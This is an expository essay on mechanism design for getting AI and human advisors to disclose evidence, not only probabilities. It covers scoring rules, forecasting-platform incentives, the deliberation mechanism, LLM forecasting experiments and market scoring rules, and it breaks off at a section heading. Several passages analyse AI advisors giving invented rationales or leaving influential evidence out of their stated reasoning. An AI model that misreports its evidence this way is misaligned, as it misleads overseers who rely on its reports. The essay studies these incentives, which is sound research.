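# Mechanisms that reward AI advisors for revealing evidence as well as conclusions

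## What accuracy scores pay for and what they leave out

Information elicitation, a field within economics and computer science, studies how to get knowledge from someone who may have reasons to withhold or distort it. Most of its results concern conclusions. For example, there are well-understood ways to pay a meteorologist so that she reports the chance of rain she believes. Less work concerns the evidence behind a conclusion: the documents, observations, test results and checkable arguments that support or weaken it.

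An advisor is a person or AI system that reports to an overseer, the person or institution that acts on the report. The advisor has evidence that the overseer lacks. Paying an AI system can mean paying its operator, but more often the payment is a number that developers use as the reward in training or to choose between systems.

Suppose a city engineer has to decide whether to plan on a bridge reopening by 1 June. The contractor has handed over 9,000 pages of schedules, inspection reports and emails, which an AI advisor has read but the engineer has not. The advisor reports its conclusion, a probability of 0.7 that the bridge will open on time. Its evidence is in the documents and includes a confirmed delivery date for the steel and a record of a failed weld inspection.

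### Scoring a probability

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a reported probability and the eventual outcome into a payment. When an advisor reports a probability p that the bridge will open on time, the logarithmic rule pays ln p if it does and ln(1 − p) if it does not, so the best possible score is zero and all others are negative. The Brier score is a penalty, so lower is better. It is (1 − p)² if the bridge opens on time and p² if it does not.

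Both rules are proper, meaning that an advisor gets its best expected score by reporting its true belief. Under the Brier score, an advisor that believes q and reports p has an expected penalty of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The advisor controls only the first term, which is zero when p = q. Under the logarithmic rule, the expected score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope with respect to p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is also zero when p = q.

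Plenty of reasonable-looking formulas lack this property. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives the example of paying p if the event happens and 1 − p if it does not. An advisor who believes 0.7 then expects 0.3 + 0.4p, which goes on rising until p reaches 1. Here are all three formulas for an advisor whose true belief is 0.7:

| Reported probability | Expected logarithmic score (higher is better) | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected pay under the improper rule (higher is better) |
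|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.693 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | −0.632 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 0.7 | −0.611 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| 0.8 | −0.639 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | −0.765 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | −∞ | 0.30 | 0.70 |

A proper score also rewards the advisor for reading the evidence. If its belief is 0.5 before it opens the files, its expected Brier penalty is 0.25. Reading lowers the expected penalty to 0.21 if the files are equally likely to move its belief to 0.7 or 0.3, and to 0.09 if they are equally likely to move it to 0.9 or 0.1. So the advisor has a reason to find evidence, and that reason is stronger when the evidence is more informative.

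Economists call a scheme incentive compatible when honest reporting is each participant's best choice under stated assumptions. For a proper scoring rule, the assumptions are that the advisor cares only about its expected score and that the payment is the score. Small changes to the payment can break the second assumption. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, examined the version of the Brier score then used by Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. It averaged the penalty over the life of a question, and a question closed early if the event happened. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks and no chance after that, on a question that otherwise runs for a year. The first two weeks make up the whole score if the event happens, but only 2/52 of it if the event does not. A forecaster who believes the chance is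 10% therefore gets the best expected score by reporting 74% for those two weeks.

Contests cause a different problem, because a prize for first place rewards winning, and the forecast with the highest expected score is not always the most likely to win. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, looked for the equilibrium of such contests, a set of strategies in which no participant can gain by changing only their own. If two contestants forecast one event, and one knows that its true chance is 0.7 while the other knows nothing, then in equilibrium the informed contestant reports 1 and the uninformed one picks 0 or 1 by coin toss. The informed contestant wins 60% of the time, but would win only 50% by honestly reporting 0.7 against the same opponent.

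Monroe and colleagues proved that a longer contest does not always fix this, contrary to what many people assumed. In their example, an informed contestant forecasts at least 32 events, each with a chance of 0.9 or 0.1, while its rivals honestly report something close to 0.5. The contestant does better by reporting 0.7 and 0.3, because the less extreme reports protect its lead against bad luck. When an overseer sees 0.7 on the leaderboard, the contestant's actual belief may therefore be 0.9.

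### Where the evidence drops out

Leaving those troubles aside, suppose the engineer pays two advisors by a plain Brier score, and neither has any other interests. Both report a 0.7 probability that the bridge will open on time. The first relied on the steel delivery date and the weld inspection, while the second never opened the project files and went by the contractor's record on earlier jobs. Each gets a penalty of 0.09 if the bridge opens on time and 0.49 if it is late. The formula uses only the probability and the outcome, so an advisor earns nothing extra for attaching two pages of references to the files.

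So disclosure earns the advisor nothing and usually leaves it worse off. Writing up evidence takes effort or computation, and when payment depends on how advisors compare, disclosure also helps a rival. Suppose the engineer pays the first advisor for how much it beats a competitor whose forecast is still 0.5. The first advisor's belief is 0.7, so it expects a penalty of 0.21 against the competitor's 0.25, a lead of 0.04. If it publishes the delivery date and the inspection record, the competitor also moves to 0.7 and the lead falls to zero.

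The engineer can use the evidence in at least three ways that she can't use the number. One is to avoid double counting. Suppose she starts from even odds, and each advisor's evidence, taken alone, justifies 0.7, which is odds of 7 to 3. If the two bodies of evidence are independent, the odds multiply to 49 to 9 and she should believe about 0.84. If both advisors read the same document, she should stay at 0.7. Both advisors report 0.7 in either case. Neyman gives the example of two medical tests, where one tends to give a false positive whenever the other does. A patient who treats them as independent will update too far.

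She may also want to check whether the weld passed a second inspection that the contractor filed elsewhere. One phone call would settle that, but only if she knows about the failed weld.

She also has to make decisions that the question did not cover. A probability for 1 June helps her decide whether to plan on that date, but not whether to pay for weekend shifts or find another steel supplier, because that choice depends on what is likely to cause the delay. An advisor asked only about the opening date could also be perfectly calibrated and never mention a failed weld, even though the weld affects how much weight the bridge can carry once it is open.

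### Two advisors, two bits

Pooling the probabilities of honest and accurate advisors cannot always replace seeing their evidence. Suppose two advisors each see the result of a separate fair coin toss, recorded as 0 or 1, and neither sees the other's. The event occurs if the two results differ. Whatever one advisor sees, the other result is equally likely to match it or not, so both advisors honestly report 0.5. But anyone who saw both results would know for certain whether the event occurs.

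Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021) use this example in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* to show what can go wrong when people share their beliefs but not the evidence behind them. Earlier work by Robert Aumann and Scott Aaronson had shown that two ideal reasoners who start from the same assumptions can reach agreement by taking turns to state their current estimates. The number of bits they must exchange to get close does not depend on how much each of them knows. In the two-bit case they agree before anyone speaks, and repeating "0.5" would change nothing. Both report honestly, and each receives a Brier penalty of 0.25, the best either can expect alone. Someone who had both bits would receive a penalty of zero.

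The bits are what economists call complements, meaning that each is more valuable to someone who already has the other. Learning the first bit reduces expected squared error by 0.25 for someone who knows the second, and by nothing for someone who does not. Two inspectors' reports on the same weld are instead substitutes, because someone who has read one gains less from the other. Frongillo and colleagues proved that if the evidence satisfies a strong form of the substitutes condition, advisors who nearly agree are also close to what they would believe after pooling all their evidence. An overseer in that position can do well with conclusions alone, but she would need to know something about the evidence to know that she is in it.

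*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) shows that the problem can persist with any number of advisors. In its example, each advisor receives a random number, and the right action depends on sums of those numbers, so no single number gives any hint of it. The advisors can settle on an action that is almost certainly wrong, even though a listener who heard every number could pick the right one.

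It is unclear how often real evidence looks like this. Pure cases are probably rare, but milder ones are easy to think of. For example, a steel delivery date means little without the date the crane leaves the site, and different advisors may know the two dates.

### What happened on forecasting platforms

Public forecasting sites have scored people on accuracy for years, and the incentive to withhold reasoning is visible there. Sempere and Lawsen looked at Good Judgment Open, CSET-Foretell and Metaculus, where users post probabilities on questions about world events and can add comments. Most forecasts on Good Judgment Open had no comment. Among the ten highest-ranked forecasters on Metaculus, one commented on 60% of the questions they forecast, but the other nine commented on 21% or fewer, including two who commented on less than 2%. In a Metaculus tournament on AI progress with a $50,000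 prize, the organizers eventually required at least three comments from each participant. One top-ten forecaster reported commenting less over time after "realizing that it's better for me not to share."

The comment rates are weaker evidence than the quotation. People often skip unpaid work such as writing comments even when no rival would benefit from it, so the rates cannot show whether forecasters are avoiding effort or withholding information strategically. Sempere and Lawsen suggest, as a natural hypothesis, that the rates would be higher without the disincentive to share. They also argue that selection can have an effect even if nobody withholds information deliberately. If generous forecasters help others and get nothing back, they gradually fall in the rankings, and people who share less take the top places.

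The same incentive that favours silence also favours misleading rivals, which is worse. Traders on the betting site PredictIt have occasionally produced fake polls. After one doubtful poll put the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow, the price of a bet on her re-election fell from 78 cents to 63 before recovering to 70. Forecasting sites have some protection against this because everyone's probabilities are visible. A developer at Cultivate Labs, which builds the software behind Good Judgment Open, made this point in the comments under an earlier forum post by Sempere and Lawsen. He agreed that he had an incentive to keep new information to himself, but said that a forecaster who writes a misleading rationale still has to post a forecast that contradicts it. The visible forecast protects rivals from being fooled, but it gives them very little of the evidence.

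As a remedy, Sempere and Lawsen propose choosing a set of forecasters and rewarding all of them according to the accuracy of the group's forecasts. In the two-bit case, each advisor expects a penalty of 0.25 when scored separately and has no reason to share its bit. Group scoring leads the advisors to tell each other their bits, which reduces the penalty to zero. A related proposal adds the group's Brier score to the forecaster's own, so that a forecaster does best by improving both.

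That second scheme works only if organizers pay advisors their scores directly. If they use the scores to divide a fixed prize instead, helping everyone equally leaves each share unchanged, so advisors lose their reason to cooperate. But if they pay the scores directly, they cannot know in advance how much the tournament will cost. Group scoring also pays a member who contributes nothing as much as one who does the reading. At best, it solves only part of the engineer's problem, because it gives advisors a reason to show their evidence to each other but not to her.

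Platforms have since added other rewards and requirements, mostly without changing the basic accuracy score. When Metaculus launched its Metaculus Cup series, it set aside $1,500 of a $5,000 prize pool for the ten best comments, which its staff would pick for qualities such as clear reasoning, valuable information or catching a mistake in the community's forecast. The fall 2026 edition (Metaculus, 2026) has a small group reward, in which the pool grows by $2,500 if the community's combined forecast beats that of a guest forecaster. In the spring 2026 tournament for forecasting bots, Metaculus required every bot to post a comment explaining its reasoning with each forecast, but under such a requirement a bot loses nothing if its comment leaves out what mattered.

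Rationales from AI forecasters are now easy to get. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents the reasoning of three AI forecasting services alongside their probabilities. AI forecasters' probabilities are now about as good as those of the best human forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been 20 points. An overseer can therefore get a good probability from an AI forecaster, but accuracy contests do not measure whether the accompanying rationale contains the evidence that produced it.

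### What an advisor can disclose

A payment scheme has to treat several kinds of evidence differently. The simplest is checkable evidence. When the advisor cites page 4,112, the engineer can open it and see the failed inspection, so she does not need to trust the advisor about what is on the page. She still relies on the advisor to choose which pages to cite, because it could limit itself to true documents and still leave out one that supports the opposite conclusion.

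The engineer cannot check some of the advisor's reports. Suppose the advisor also took part in an unrecorded call with the site manager and reports that he hesitated when the crane came up. That may be the most informative thing the advisor knows, but an advisor that gains from a persuasive rationale could invent the hesitation without penalty. Any reward for such reports has to depend on something besides the report itself, such as a later outcome or the account of another participant in the call.

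An argument is different again, because it may contain no new facts. The advisor might show that the remaining tasks, done in the only order the schedule allows, take eleven weeks when there are nine left. The engineer already had all the information in that argument. An ideal reasoner would have drawn the conclusion already and gained nothing from being told it, but it could be very useful to a real engineer with 9,000 unread pages. She can check an argument step by step, although this may take longer than she has. *Tell Me Why* (2025) calls it challenging to capture the value of explanations with standard Bayesian models, which describe how a reasoner should revise probabilities in light of new evidence.

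Last, an AI advisor can say what influenced its answer, as in "I said 0.7 mainly because of the steel date." This is a claim about the advisor, and it can be false even if the steel date is real and relevant. That may not matter much for deciding about the bridge, since a relevant fact is useful whether or not it influenced the advisor. It matters a lot if she wants to know whether to trust the advisor on the next bridge. She can't confirm the claim by opening the file. She would need to test the advisor itself, for example by running it again with the steel date removed.

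### What a payment can be calculated against

To pay for any of this, the engineer needs a settlement, meaning something to calculate the payment against. Possible schemes differ mainly in what they use as the settlement.

She can wait until 1 June, see whether the bridge is open, and then work out how much her own forecast improved after she read the evidence. The deliberation mechanism in *Tell Me Why* pays experts roughly according to this improvement.

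Often the outcome needed to score an advisor's report will not arrive in time, or ever. For example, nobody will observe whether a bridge would have lasted longer with a different steel. The person seeking advice can then compare the report with those of other advisors who looked at the same thing. Peer prediction does this by rewarding a report for how well it predicts the others.

Or she can rely on her own judgement, or that of a language model standing in for her, and pay for evidence that she finds informative when she reads it. This needs neither an outcome nor a second advisor, and Metaculus did it with its prize for comments. But an explanation that reads well is not always correct, a weakness that Sempere and Lawsen had already noted in contests for the best reasoning. Good writing is much less likely to sway a score based on a known outcome, so it makes sense to see first what such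 scores can achieve alone.

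## Paying for how much the evidence improves the overseer's forecast

The deliberation mechanism in *Tell Me Why* scores the forecast of whoever reads the advisor's report, whereas an ordinary scoring rule scores the advisor's own probability. The advisor earns money by making that reader's forecast more accurate, so it has some incentive to inform the reader.

The mechanism splits the overseer's job in two. Suppose the engineer pays for the advice and makes the decisions, while a planner in her office reads the reports and keeps a running forecast. (*Tell Me Why* calls the engineer's role the principal and the planner's role the supervisor.) The process has four steps:

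1. The planner starts from a forecast that everyone accepts, say 0.5.
2. Advisors arrive one at a time. Each one sees all earlier reports and forecasts, then submits a probability and, if it chooses, a rationale.
3. After each report, the planner states his new forecast to the engineer.
4. On 1 June the engineer sees whether the bridge is open and pays everyone. An advisor gets the change in the planner's logarithmic score from just before its report to just after, times a multiplier. The planner gets the score of every forecast he stated, minus the score of the starting forecast.

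Suppose an advisor sends the steel delivery date, and the planner raises the probability that the bridge will open on time from 0.5 to 0.7. If the bridge opens on time, the advisor earns ln 0.7 − ln 0.5 = 0.336 nats (the nat is the unit of information when logarithms are natural). If the bridge is late, the advisor loses 0.511. A second advisor then sends the failed weld inspection, and the planner lowers the probability to 0.6. The second advisor earns 0.288 nats if the bridge is late and loses 0.154 if it opens on time. Market scoring rules also pay each forecaster for improving on the previous forecast, but they score the forecasters' own probabilities.

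### What a rationale adds to a probability

The planner wants rationales because the advisors' evidence may overlap. Suppose two advisors have both read the steel delivery date, which multiplies the odds of an on-time opening by 7. One also knows about the failed weld, and the other about a crane booking that ends too early. Each problem divides the odds by 3. Starting from even odds, both advisors arrive at 7 to 3 and honestly report 0.7. But someone with all three facts would put the odds at 7 to 9, a probability of 0.44, so the combined evidence favours a delay even though both advisors think an on-time opening is likely.

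*Tell Me Why* turns this into a general model. Each advisor's evidence consists of independent pieces, some of which other advisors also hold. The model measures evidence in log odds, so independent pieces add up. An advisor's probability reveals only the total, while its rationale reveals the individual pieces. Any two advisors share, on average, a fraction ρ of their evidence, called the overlap. A second parameter, α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly later advisors run out of new evidence to contribute.

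One unit is the amount of evidence that an advisor holds on average. If advisors report only probabilities, the planner can do no better than add up their totals and shrink the sum to allow for the average overlap, which gives him t/(1 + (t − 1)ρ) units in expectation after t advisors. With rationales, he can count each piece of evidence once, which gives him 1 + (1 − ρ) + (1 − ρ)^(1+α) + (1 − ρ)^(1+2α) and so on, with one term per advisor. When ρ and α are both 0.5, three advisors provide 3/2 = 1.5 units without rationales and 1 + 0.5 + 0.35 = 1.85 with them.

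| Number of advisors | Expected evidence, probabilities only | Expected evidence, with rationales |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.85 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 2.28 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 2.63 |
| Limit | 2.00 | 2.71 |

If one unit moves the planner from 0.5 to 0.7, then 1.5 units move him to 0.78 and 1.85 units to 0.83. The limits correspond to 0.84 and 0.91.

Rationales add nothing when the overlap is 0 or 1, because the planner then knows whether to add up the totals or count only one. For overlaps in between, rationales help most when α is small, because each new advisor still has a lot to add. When α is 1 and the overlap is 0.5, both columns approach 2 units, and rationales only get the planner there sooner.

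Overlap is also harmless if the planner knows exactly what the advisors share. Suppose he has read the steel date himself and knows that both advisors used it. He can multiply their odds and divide once by 7, which gives the right answer, (7/3 × 7/3)/7 = 7/9, without a rationale. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, tested this correction with language models. Three agents each saw a private sensor reading that was right 70% of the time and a shared inspection result. For both main models, the agents' probabilities were enough to recover the exact answer in all 32 possible patterns of readings.

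In another of Chu and Shen's tasks, one agent knew what a customer had ordered, another knew the specifications of the delivered product, and the question was whether the two were compatible. Pooling the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, compared with all 60 when a model was given the underlying facts. These facts are informative mainly in combination, like the two coin tosses in the earlier example. *Tell Me Why* assumes that pieces of evidence simply add up, so it leaves out such cases and probably understates the value of rationales.

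### Why advisors would still skip the rationale

*Tell Me Why* proves that advisors would not volunteer rationales, even though the planner does better with rationales and advisors earn money when he does better.

The planner receives a proper score, so he does best by stating what he believes. He has no evidence of his own, while the latest advisor has seen every earlier report as well as its own evidence. If he trusts that advisor, he should adopt its probability. An advisor that reports only 0.7 therefore changes his forecast as much, and is paid as much, as one that reports 0.7 with two pages of references. If the references take any effort to write, the advisor does better to leave them out.

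Rationales still raise the planner's expected score whenever the overlap is strictly between 0 and 1. In the model, this gain comes entirely from later advisors, who can see which pieces of evidence are already in the forecast and send him better probabilities, and not from his own reading of the rationale. The advisor who writes the rationale bears the burden of writing it, but the benefit goes to everyone after that advisor.

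The planner can solve this by announcing in advance that he will leave his stated forecast unchanged whenever a report arrives without a rationale. An advisor who sends only a number then gets nothing. One who includes a rationale gets the expected improvement times the multiplier, minus the cost of writing. If that is positive, disclosure is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which also requires that everyone's beliefs fit the strategies and follow Bayes' rule as reports come in.

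In this equilibrium, advisors report honest probabilities, and any other report would strictly lower their expected reward. An advisor that believes the probability is 0.7 expects to gain 0.082 nats if it persuades the planner of 0.7, but to lose 0.071 nats if it persuades him of 0.9.

The theorem shows that this equilibrium exists, but not that it is the only one. If the planner cannot check rationales and expects them to be worthless, he will never change his forecast in response to them. Advisors then have no reason to write anything useful, so his low expectations turn out to be correct. An overseer who starts using the scheme would have to convince advisors that she reads what they send.

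### What the payment has to cover

For an advisor who moves the forecast from 0.5 to a true 0.7, the expected improvement is 0.7 × 0.336 − 0.3 × 0.511, or about 0.082 nats. If writing the rationale takes one unit of effort, the multiplier has to be above 1/0.082, or about 12.2. With a multiplier of 13, the advisor expects to receive 1.07 on average, but it actually gains 4.4 if the event happens and loses 6.6 if it doesn't. The theory assumes that advisors care only about the average, but a human consultant might well refuse those terms.

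Later advisors usually need a larger multiplier. Moving the forecast from 0.7 to a true 0.6 raises the expected score by only 0.023 nats, so a cost of 1 requires a multiplier above 44. *Tell Me Why* allows a different multiplier for each position in the sequence, but the engineer would have to set these in advance by estimating how much the advisors know and how much of their knowledge overlaps.

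Under this condition, the required multiplier depends on the improvement an advisor in a given position can expect on average, over everything it might have found. But the advisor decides whether to write a rationale after it has seen its evidence. If that evidence only justifies moving the forecast from 0.5 to 0.55, the expected improvement is 0.005 nats. A multiplier of 13 then pays 0.065 for a rationale that costs 1, so the advisor will stay silent. To get rationales from advisors with weak evidence, the engineer would have to pay much more for every rationale.

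No multiplier helps when pieces of evidence cancel each other out. Suppose an advisor has found the steel delivery date and the failed weld, and together they leave the planner's forecast at 0.5. The payment is then zero whether or not the bridge opens on time, even though the engineer needs both facts for her other decisions. She could solve this by asking for more forecasts, such as whether the steel will arrive by 10 May and whether the weld will pass a second inspection, so that each fact would change at least one forecast. But she has to think of these questions first, and she may not know about the weld.

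### A rationale, but not necessarily the true one

The equilibrium is only weakly truthful for rationales. An advisor has no incentive to lie about its evidence, but also none to tell the truth, because any rationale that fits the reported probability moves the planner's forecast by the same amount and earns the same payment.

Suppose an advisor forecasts 0.7 because of the steel date, but its rationale cites the contractor's good record on earlier jobs, which would also justify 0.7. The planner moves to 0.7, which is the right forecast, and the advisor collects its usual payment. Then a second advisor arrives whose only evidence is also the steel date. It sees no mention of the date, concludes that its evidence is new, and multiplies the odds by 7/3 a second time. The planner ends up at 0.84 when he should have stayed at 0.7.

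*Tell Me Why* proposes to fix this by also giving each advisor a share of the planner's later scores. In this example, the planner's expected score is −0.611 if he stays at 0.7 and −0.677 if he moves to 0.84, so the false rationale lowers it by 0.066 nats. An advisor with a share of his later scores would bear part of that loss. The proposal is only a sketch, with no theorem of its own, and depends on several assumptions.

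This deterrent against false rationales works only if another advisor comes later, so the last advisor has no reason to be truthful. The later evidence also has to overlap with either the true rationale or the false one. If the next advisor knows only about the weld, the planner reaches the same forecast whichever rationale he heard. Finally, later advisors have to believe what they read. If they notice the false rationale and correct for it, the planner's forecast recovers and the advisor who misled him loses little or nothing, so the deterrent weakens as later advisors get better at catching false rationales.

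Under the model's assumptions, a false rationale also takes as much effort to write as a true one. For a language model, inventing a plausible story probably takes less effort than searching 9,000 pages for the right references. If that effort reduces the advisor's payoff by 1 for a true rationale and by 0.5 for an invented one, the multiplier on the planner's later score would have to be above 0.5/0.066, or about 7.6, to outweigh the 0.5 difference.

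An AI advisor may also fail to report its real evidence without meaning to mislead anyone. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) examined a language model that forecasts events from news articles. The researchers removed one article at a time and checked whether the forecast and the written reasoning changed. In 460 cases, removing a single article moved the forecast by more than five percentage points. In 107 of those cases (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it would from random variation between runs. The model was reasoning toward an answer rather than writing a report for an overseer, and it was not rewarded for disclosure. But if an advisor leaves an article out of its rationale like this, later advisors will count that article twice, just as they would if the advisor had lied.

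### Can an overseer ignore a useful number?

The scheme depends on the planner's promise to ignore bare numbers, which he will sometimes be strongly tempted to break. Suppose the forecast stands at 0.5 and a reliable advisor sends 0.9 with no explanation. If 0.9 is right, adopting it would improve the planner's expected score by 0.368 nats. Keeping the promise helps him only through its effect on other advisors, so the temptation is strongest near the end, when few of them are left. Advisors who foresee this will send bare numbers late and expect him to adopt them.

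*Tell Me Why* suggests a separate supervisor for cases where people doubt that the principal would keep such a promise. But the supervisor also has an incentive to break it, because his own pay rises when he uses the number. Concern for his reputation may restrain him if he expects to work with the same advisors again. Taking the choice away from him would be more dependable. *Tell Me Why* also proposes using a language model, which needs no payment, as the supervisor. The engineer could then have software delete any report that lacks a rationale before the model sees it.

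The overseer may still be able to use the advisor's number. Her promise covers only the stated forecast that determines payments, so she can keep a private forecast for her decisions. If the advisor sends a bare 0.9, she can plan on the bridge opening and still record 0.5 for payment, so the advisor earns nothing. This works as long as the advisor cares only about its payment. If it also wants the bridge project to look on schedule, influencing her decision may be enough reward for sending a bare number.

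A practical version of the rule must also define what counts as a rationale. In the model, an advisor either makes the effort or does not, and the planner can tell which, but a real advisor could attach a paragraph of generalities to every number. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on whether a reader could screen out such filler. It covers 55,463 forecasts with written rationales from a geopolitical forecasting tournament held from 2011 to 2015. A language model scored each rationale for sixty patterns of reasoning, such as the use of past frequencies. A score combining these patterns had a correlation of 0.19 with forecast accuracy, and it was better at identifying poor forecasters than at identifying the best.

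Human raters did worse than the model in the same tournament. On the rationales that both had scored, the correlation with accuracy was 0.07 for the human ratings and 0.23 for the model's scores. The raters favoured long rationales, although length was almost unrelated to accuracy. In a separate dataset, however, human ratings did about as well as the model on individual forecasts. On this evidence, a language model could probably reject the emptiest rationales, but correlations this small are far too weak to show whether a given rationale is true.

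The engineer may also receive more rationales than one person can read. *Tell Me Why* has a variant in which small groups of advisors each report to a local supervisor. That supervisor passes one probability and one combined rationale to the next level, where the same rule against bare numbers applies. This keeps the reading manageable, but a fact that a local supervisor leaves out may never reach the engineer.

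### Do shared rationales improve forecasts in practice?

*Tell Me Why* contains no experiment and lists experimental validation as a next step. Several later studies have tested whether rationales are useful to other forecasters, but none compared payment schemes. These studies can help the engineer decide whether she should want rationales, but they provide little evidence on whether this payment would get them for her.

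Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test with AI forecasters in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*. They collected up to 30 documents for each of 375 yes-or-no questions from the betting site Polymarket. They gave each of three agents, all running on the same language model, the most relevant half of the documents and divided the rest among them. Each agent made a forecast, saw what the other two had sent, and forecast again.

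| What the agents exchanged | Brier score (lower is better) | Share of questions right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.206 | 74.1% |
| Probabilities only | 0.211 | 70.4% |
| Probabilities and rationales | 0.178 | 77.9% |

Giving all the documents to all three agents produced a score of 0.193, so reading each other's rationales seems to have worked about as well as having all the documents. The size of the gain is uncertain because results varied between runs. Over three runs, the main model's average score improved from 0.208 to 0.189, a smaller gain than the table suggests. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved from 0.184 to 0.163, and the weaker Llama 4 Scout improved only from 0.209 to 0.204.

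An agent's probability carries some information about its private documents, so agents who exchange only probabilities can still learn about the outcome. In Chu and Shen's sensor task, the probabilities carried all the relevant information. Li and colleagues' argument that such agents can never gain information about the outcome is therefore too strong, though their experiment does show that the agents they tested got no benefit from each other's numbers.

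Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, found a smaller effect on 202 questions from a Metaculus tournament. Three different models with the same background information saw each other's forecasts and reasoning, then revised their own forecasts. The average log loss of the group's median forecast (the logarithmic score with its sign reversed) fell from 0.501 to 0.481, with a p-value of 0.017. This was one of four comparisons, and the p-value is not adjusted for that. Three copies of the same model did not improve. The study also had no condition in which models saw only each other's numbers, so we can't tell whether sharing the reasoning helped. When each of the different models had its own information, the improvement was about the same size but not statistically significant. The background information had no clear effect on accuracy, so the models may have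 had little useful information to share.

A rationale can also help the overseer decide what to check next. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system in which a language model supervises ten independent forecasts of the same event. The Brier score was 0.1199 with no supervisor and 0.1168 with one that only read the forecasts. It fell to 0.1125 when the supervisor looked for points of disagreement, such as how often similar events had happened before, and then searched for the answer. The differences are small, but they fit the case of the failed weld, where the engineer's best response to the evidence was to make a phone call.

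Groups of language models often fail to pool evidence even when they have no reason to hide it. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) presents HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks in which the group can find the right decision only by combining clues that different members hold. In its results for 15 models, as cited by Chu and Shen, groups were right 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had all the clues. Paying an advisor for evidence may therefore do little to improve what it reveals if it does not identify which of its facts matter.

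Sometimes the advisor cannot know which evidence would help until the overseer asks. In one of Chu and Shen's tasks, one agent held a repair manual with 16 or 64 entries, and another knew which entry was needed. With messages limited to 64 tokens (word fragments), sending as much of the manual as would fit gave 74 right answers out of 100. When the agent who needed the entry asked for it first, all 100 were right. The deliberation mechanism has no step in which the planner asks a question, and adding one looks worthwhile.

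A planner can still misread the evidence when an advisor sends everything. Chu and Shen gave a model an entire table of 1,024 entries in compressed form, and it found the right entry in 22 of 25 cases. With eight times as much room to reason, it found all 25. Under the deliberation mechanism, an advisor loses money when the planner misreads its evidence, so it has an incentive to be clear as well as complete.

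The evidence from people is broadly similar, and it also covers arguments that contain no private facts. In *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues, 2026), 500 people estimated quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, first alone and then, for some of the questions, in groups of four that discussed them by text chat. The groups' agreed answers had an average error of 0.72 on a normalized scale, compared with 1.18 for the average of their members' first guesses. Groups that broke the problem into parts tended to do better than those that traded numbers. In a second study, with 240 people, groups told to break the problem down were more accurate than groups told to combine their initial guesses, which supports a causal link. The overlap model cannot represent a gain that comes from working through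 a problem together, because in that model a rationale only reveals which pieces of evidence an advisor holds.

Graeber, Roth and Schesch (2026), in *Explanations*, come closest to the payment rule because they rewarded speakers for the accuracy of their listeners' answers. Speakers recorded more than 6,900 explanations of their answers to 15 financial problems. Some listeners learned only a speaker's answer, while others also heard the explanation. The explanations improved accuracy somewhat on average, but only by helping correct answers spread. They did not curb the spread of wrong answers, even though explanations of correct answers were richer and contained better arguments. A speaker who sincerely believes a wrong answer expects to be paid for convincing the listener, and under the deliberation mechanism would learn otherwise only when the outcome is known.

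## Running a market that pays for evidence as well as forecasts

The deliberation mechanism needs a planner who reads every report and maintains the forecast. In a prediction market, advisors change a public forecast themselves, without a planner, and make or lose money on each change once the outcome is known. Most research on these markets uses a payment rule devised by the economist Robin Hanson. A 2026 proposal modifies that rule to pay for evidence too.

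### Hanson's rule

Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, lets anyone replace the current forecast, on condition that they pay the previous forecaster's score and collect their own. With a logarithmic score, an advisor that changes the probability of the eventual outcome from p to p′ receives

b × (ln p′ − ln p).

The liquidity parameter b scales all payments. Suppose the engineer sets b at 100 and opens the market at 0.5. One advisor raises the probability of an on-time opening to 0.8, and another then lowers it to 0.6.

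| Change in the forecast | Payment if the bridge opens on time | Payment if it is late |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 47.0 | −91.6 |
| 0.8 to 0.6 | −28.8 | 69.3 |
| Total from the engineer | 18.2 | −22.3 |

The forecast of 0.8 adds to one advisor's payment exactly what it subtracts from the other's, so it cancels out of the total, as does every other forecast between the first and the last. The engineer therefore pays b × (ln p_last − ln p_first) in total, however many times the forecast changes. If she starts with equal probabilities on n outcomes, she can lose at most b ln n, which is 69.3 here.

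She can reduce her expected cost by starting the market at her own probability. If she gives an on-time opening a probability of 0.9, her expected payment is at most 32.5, even if the advisors become certain. But her worst case rises to 230, which she would pay if the advisors moved the probability of a late opening from 0.1 to 1 and it did open late.

This subsidy solves a problem with ordinary betting markets, where every bet needs someone to take the other side. If one rational trader offers a bet, others will suspect that the trader knows something, so those with no reason to gamble should refuse it. Under Hanson's rule the engineer always takes the other side, so even a single advisor has a reason to trade.

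The logarithmic version also suits an overseer with several related questions, such as those about the steel delivery, the second weld inspection and the opening date. Hanson showed that the overseer's maximum expected cost is no higher when the market covers all combinations of these events than when it covers each event separately. An advisor could bet that the bridge will be late if the weld fails, without changing the forecast for the weld itself. The engineer would then learn how the opening date depends on the weld, which is part of what a good rationale would include. However, the computation can become unmanageable as the number of events grows.

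### Who trades at once and who waits

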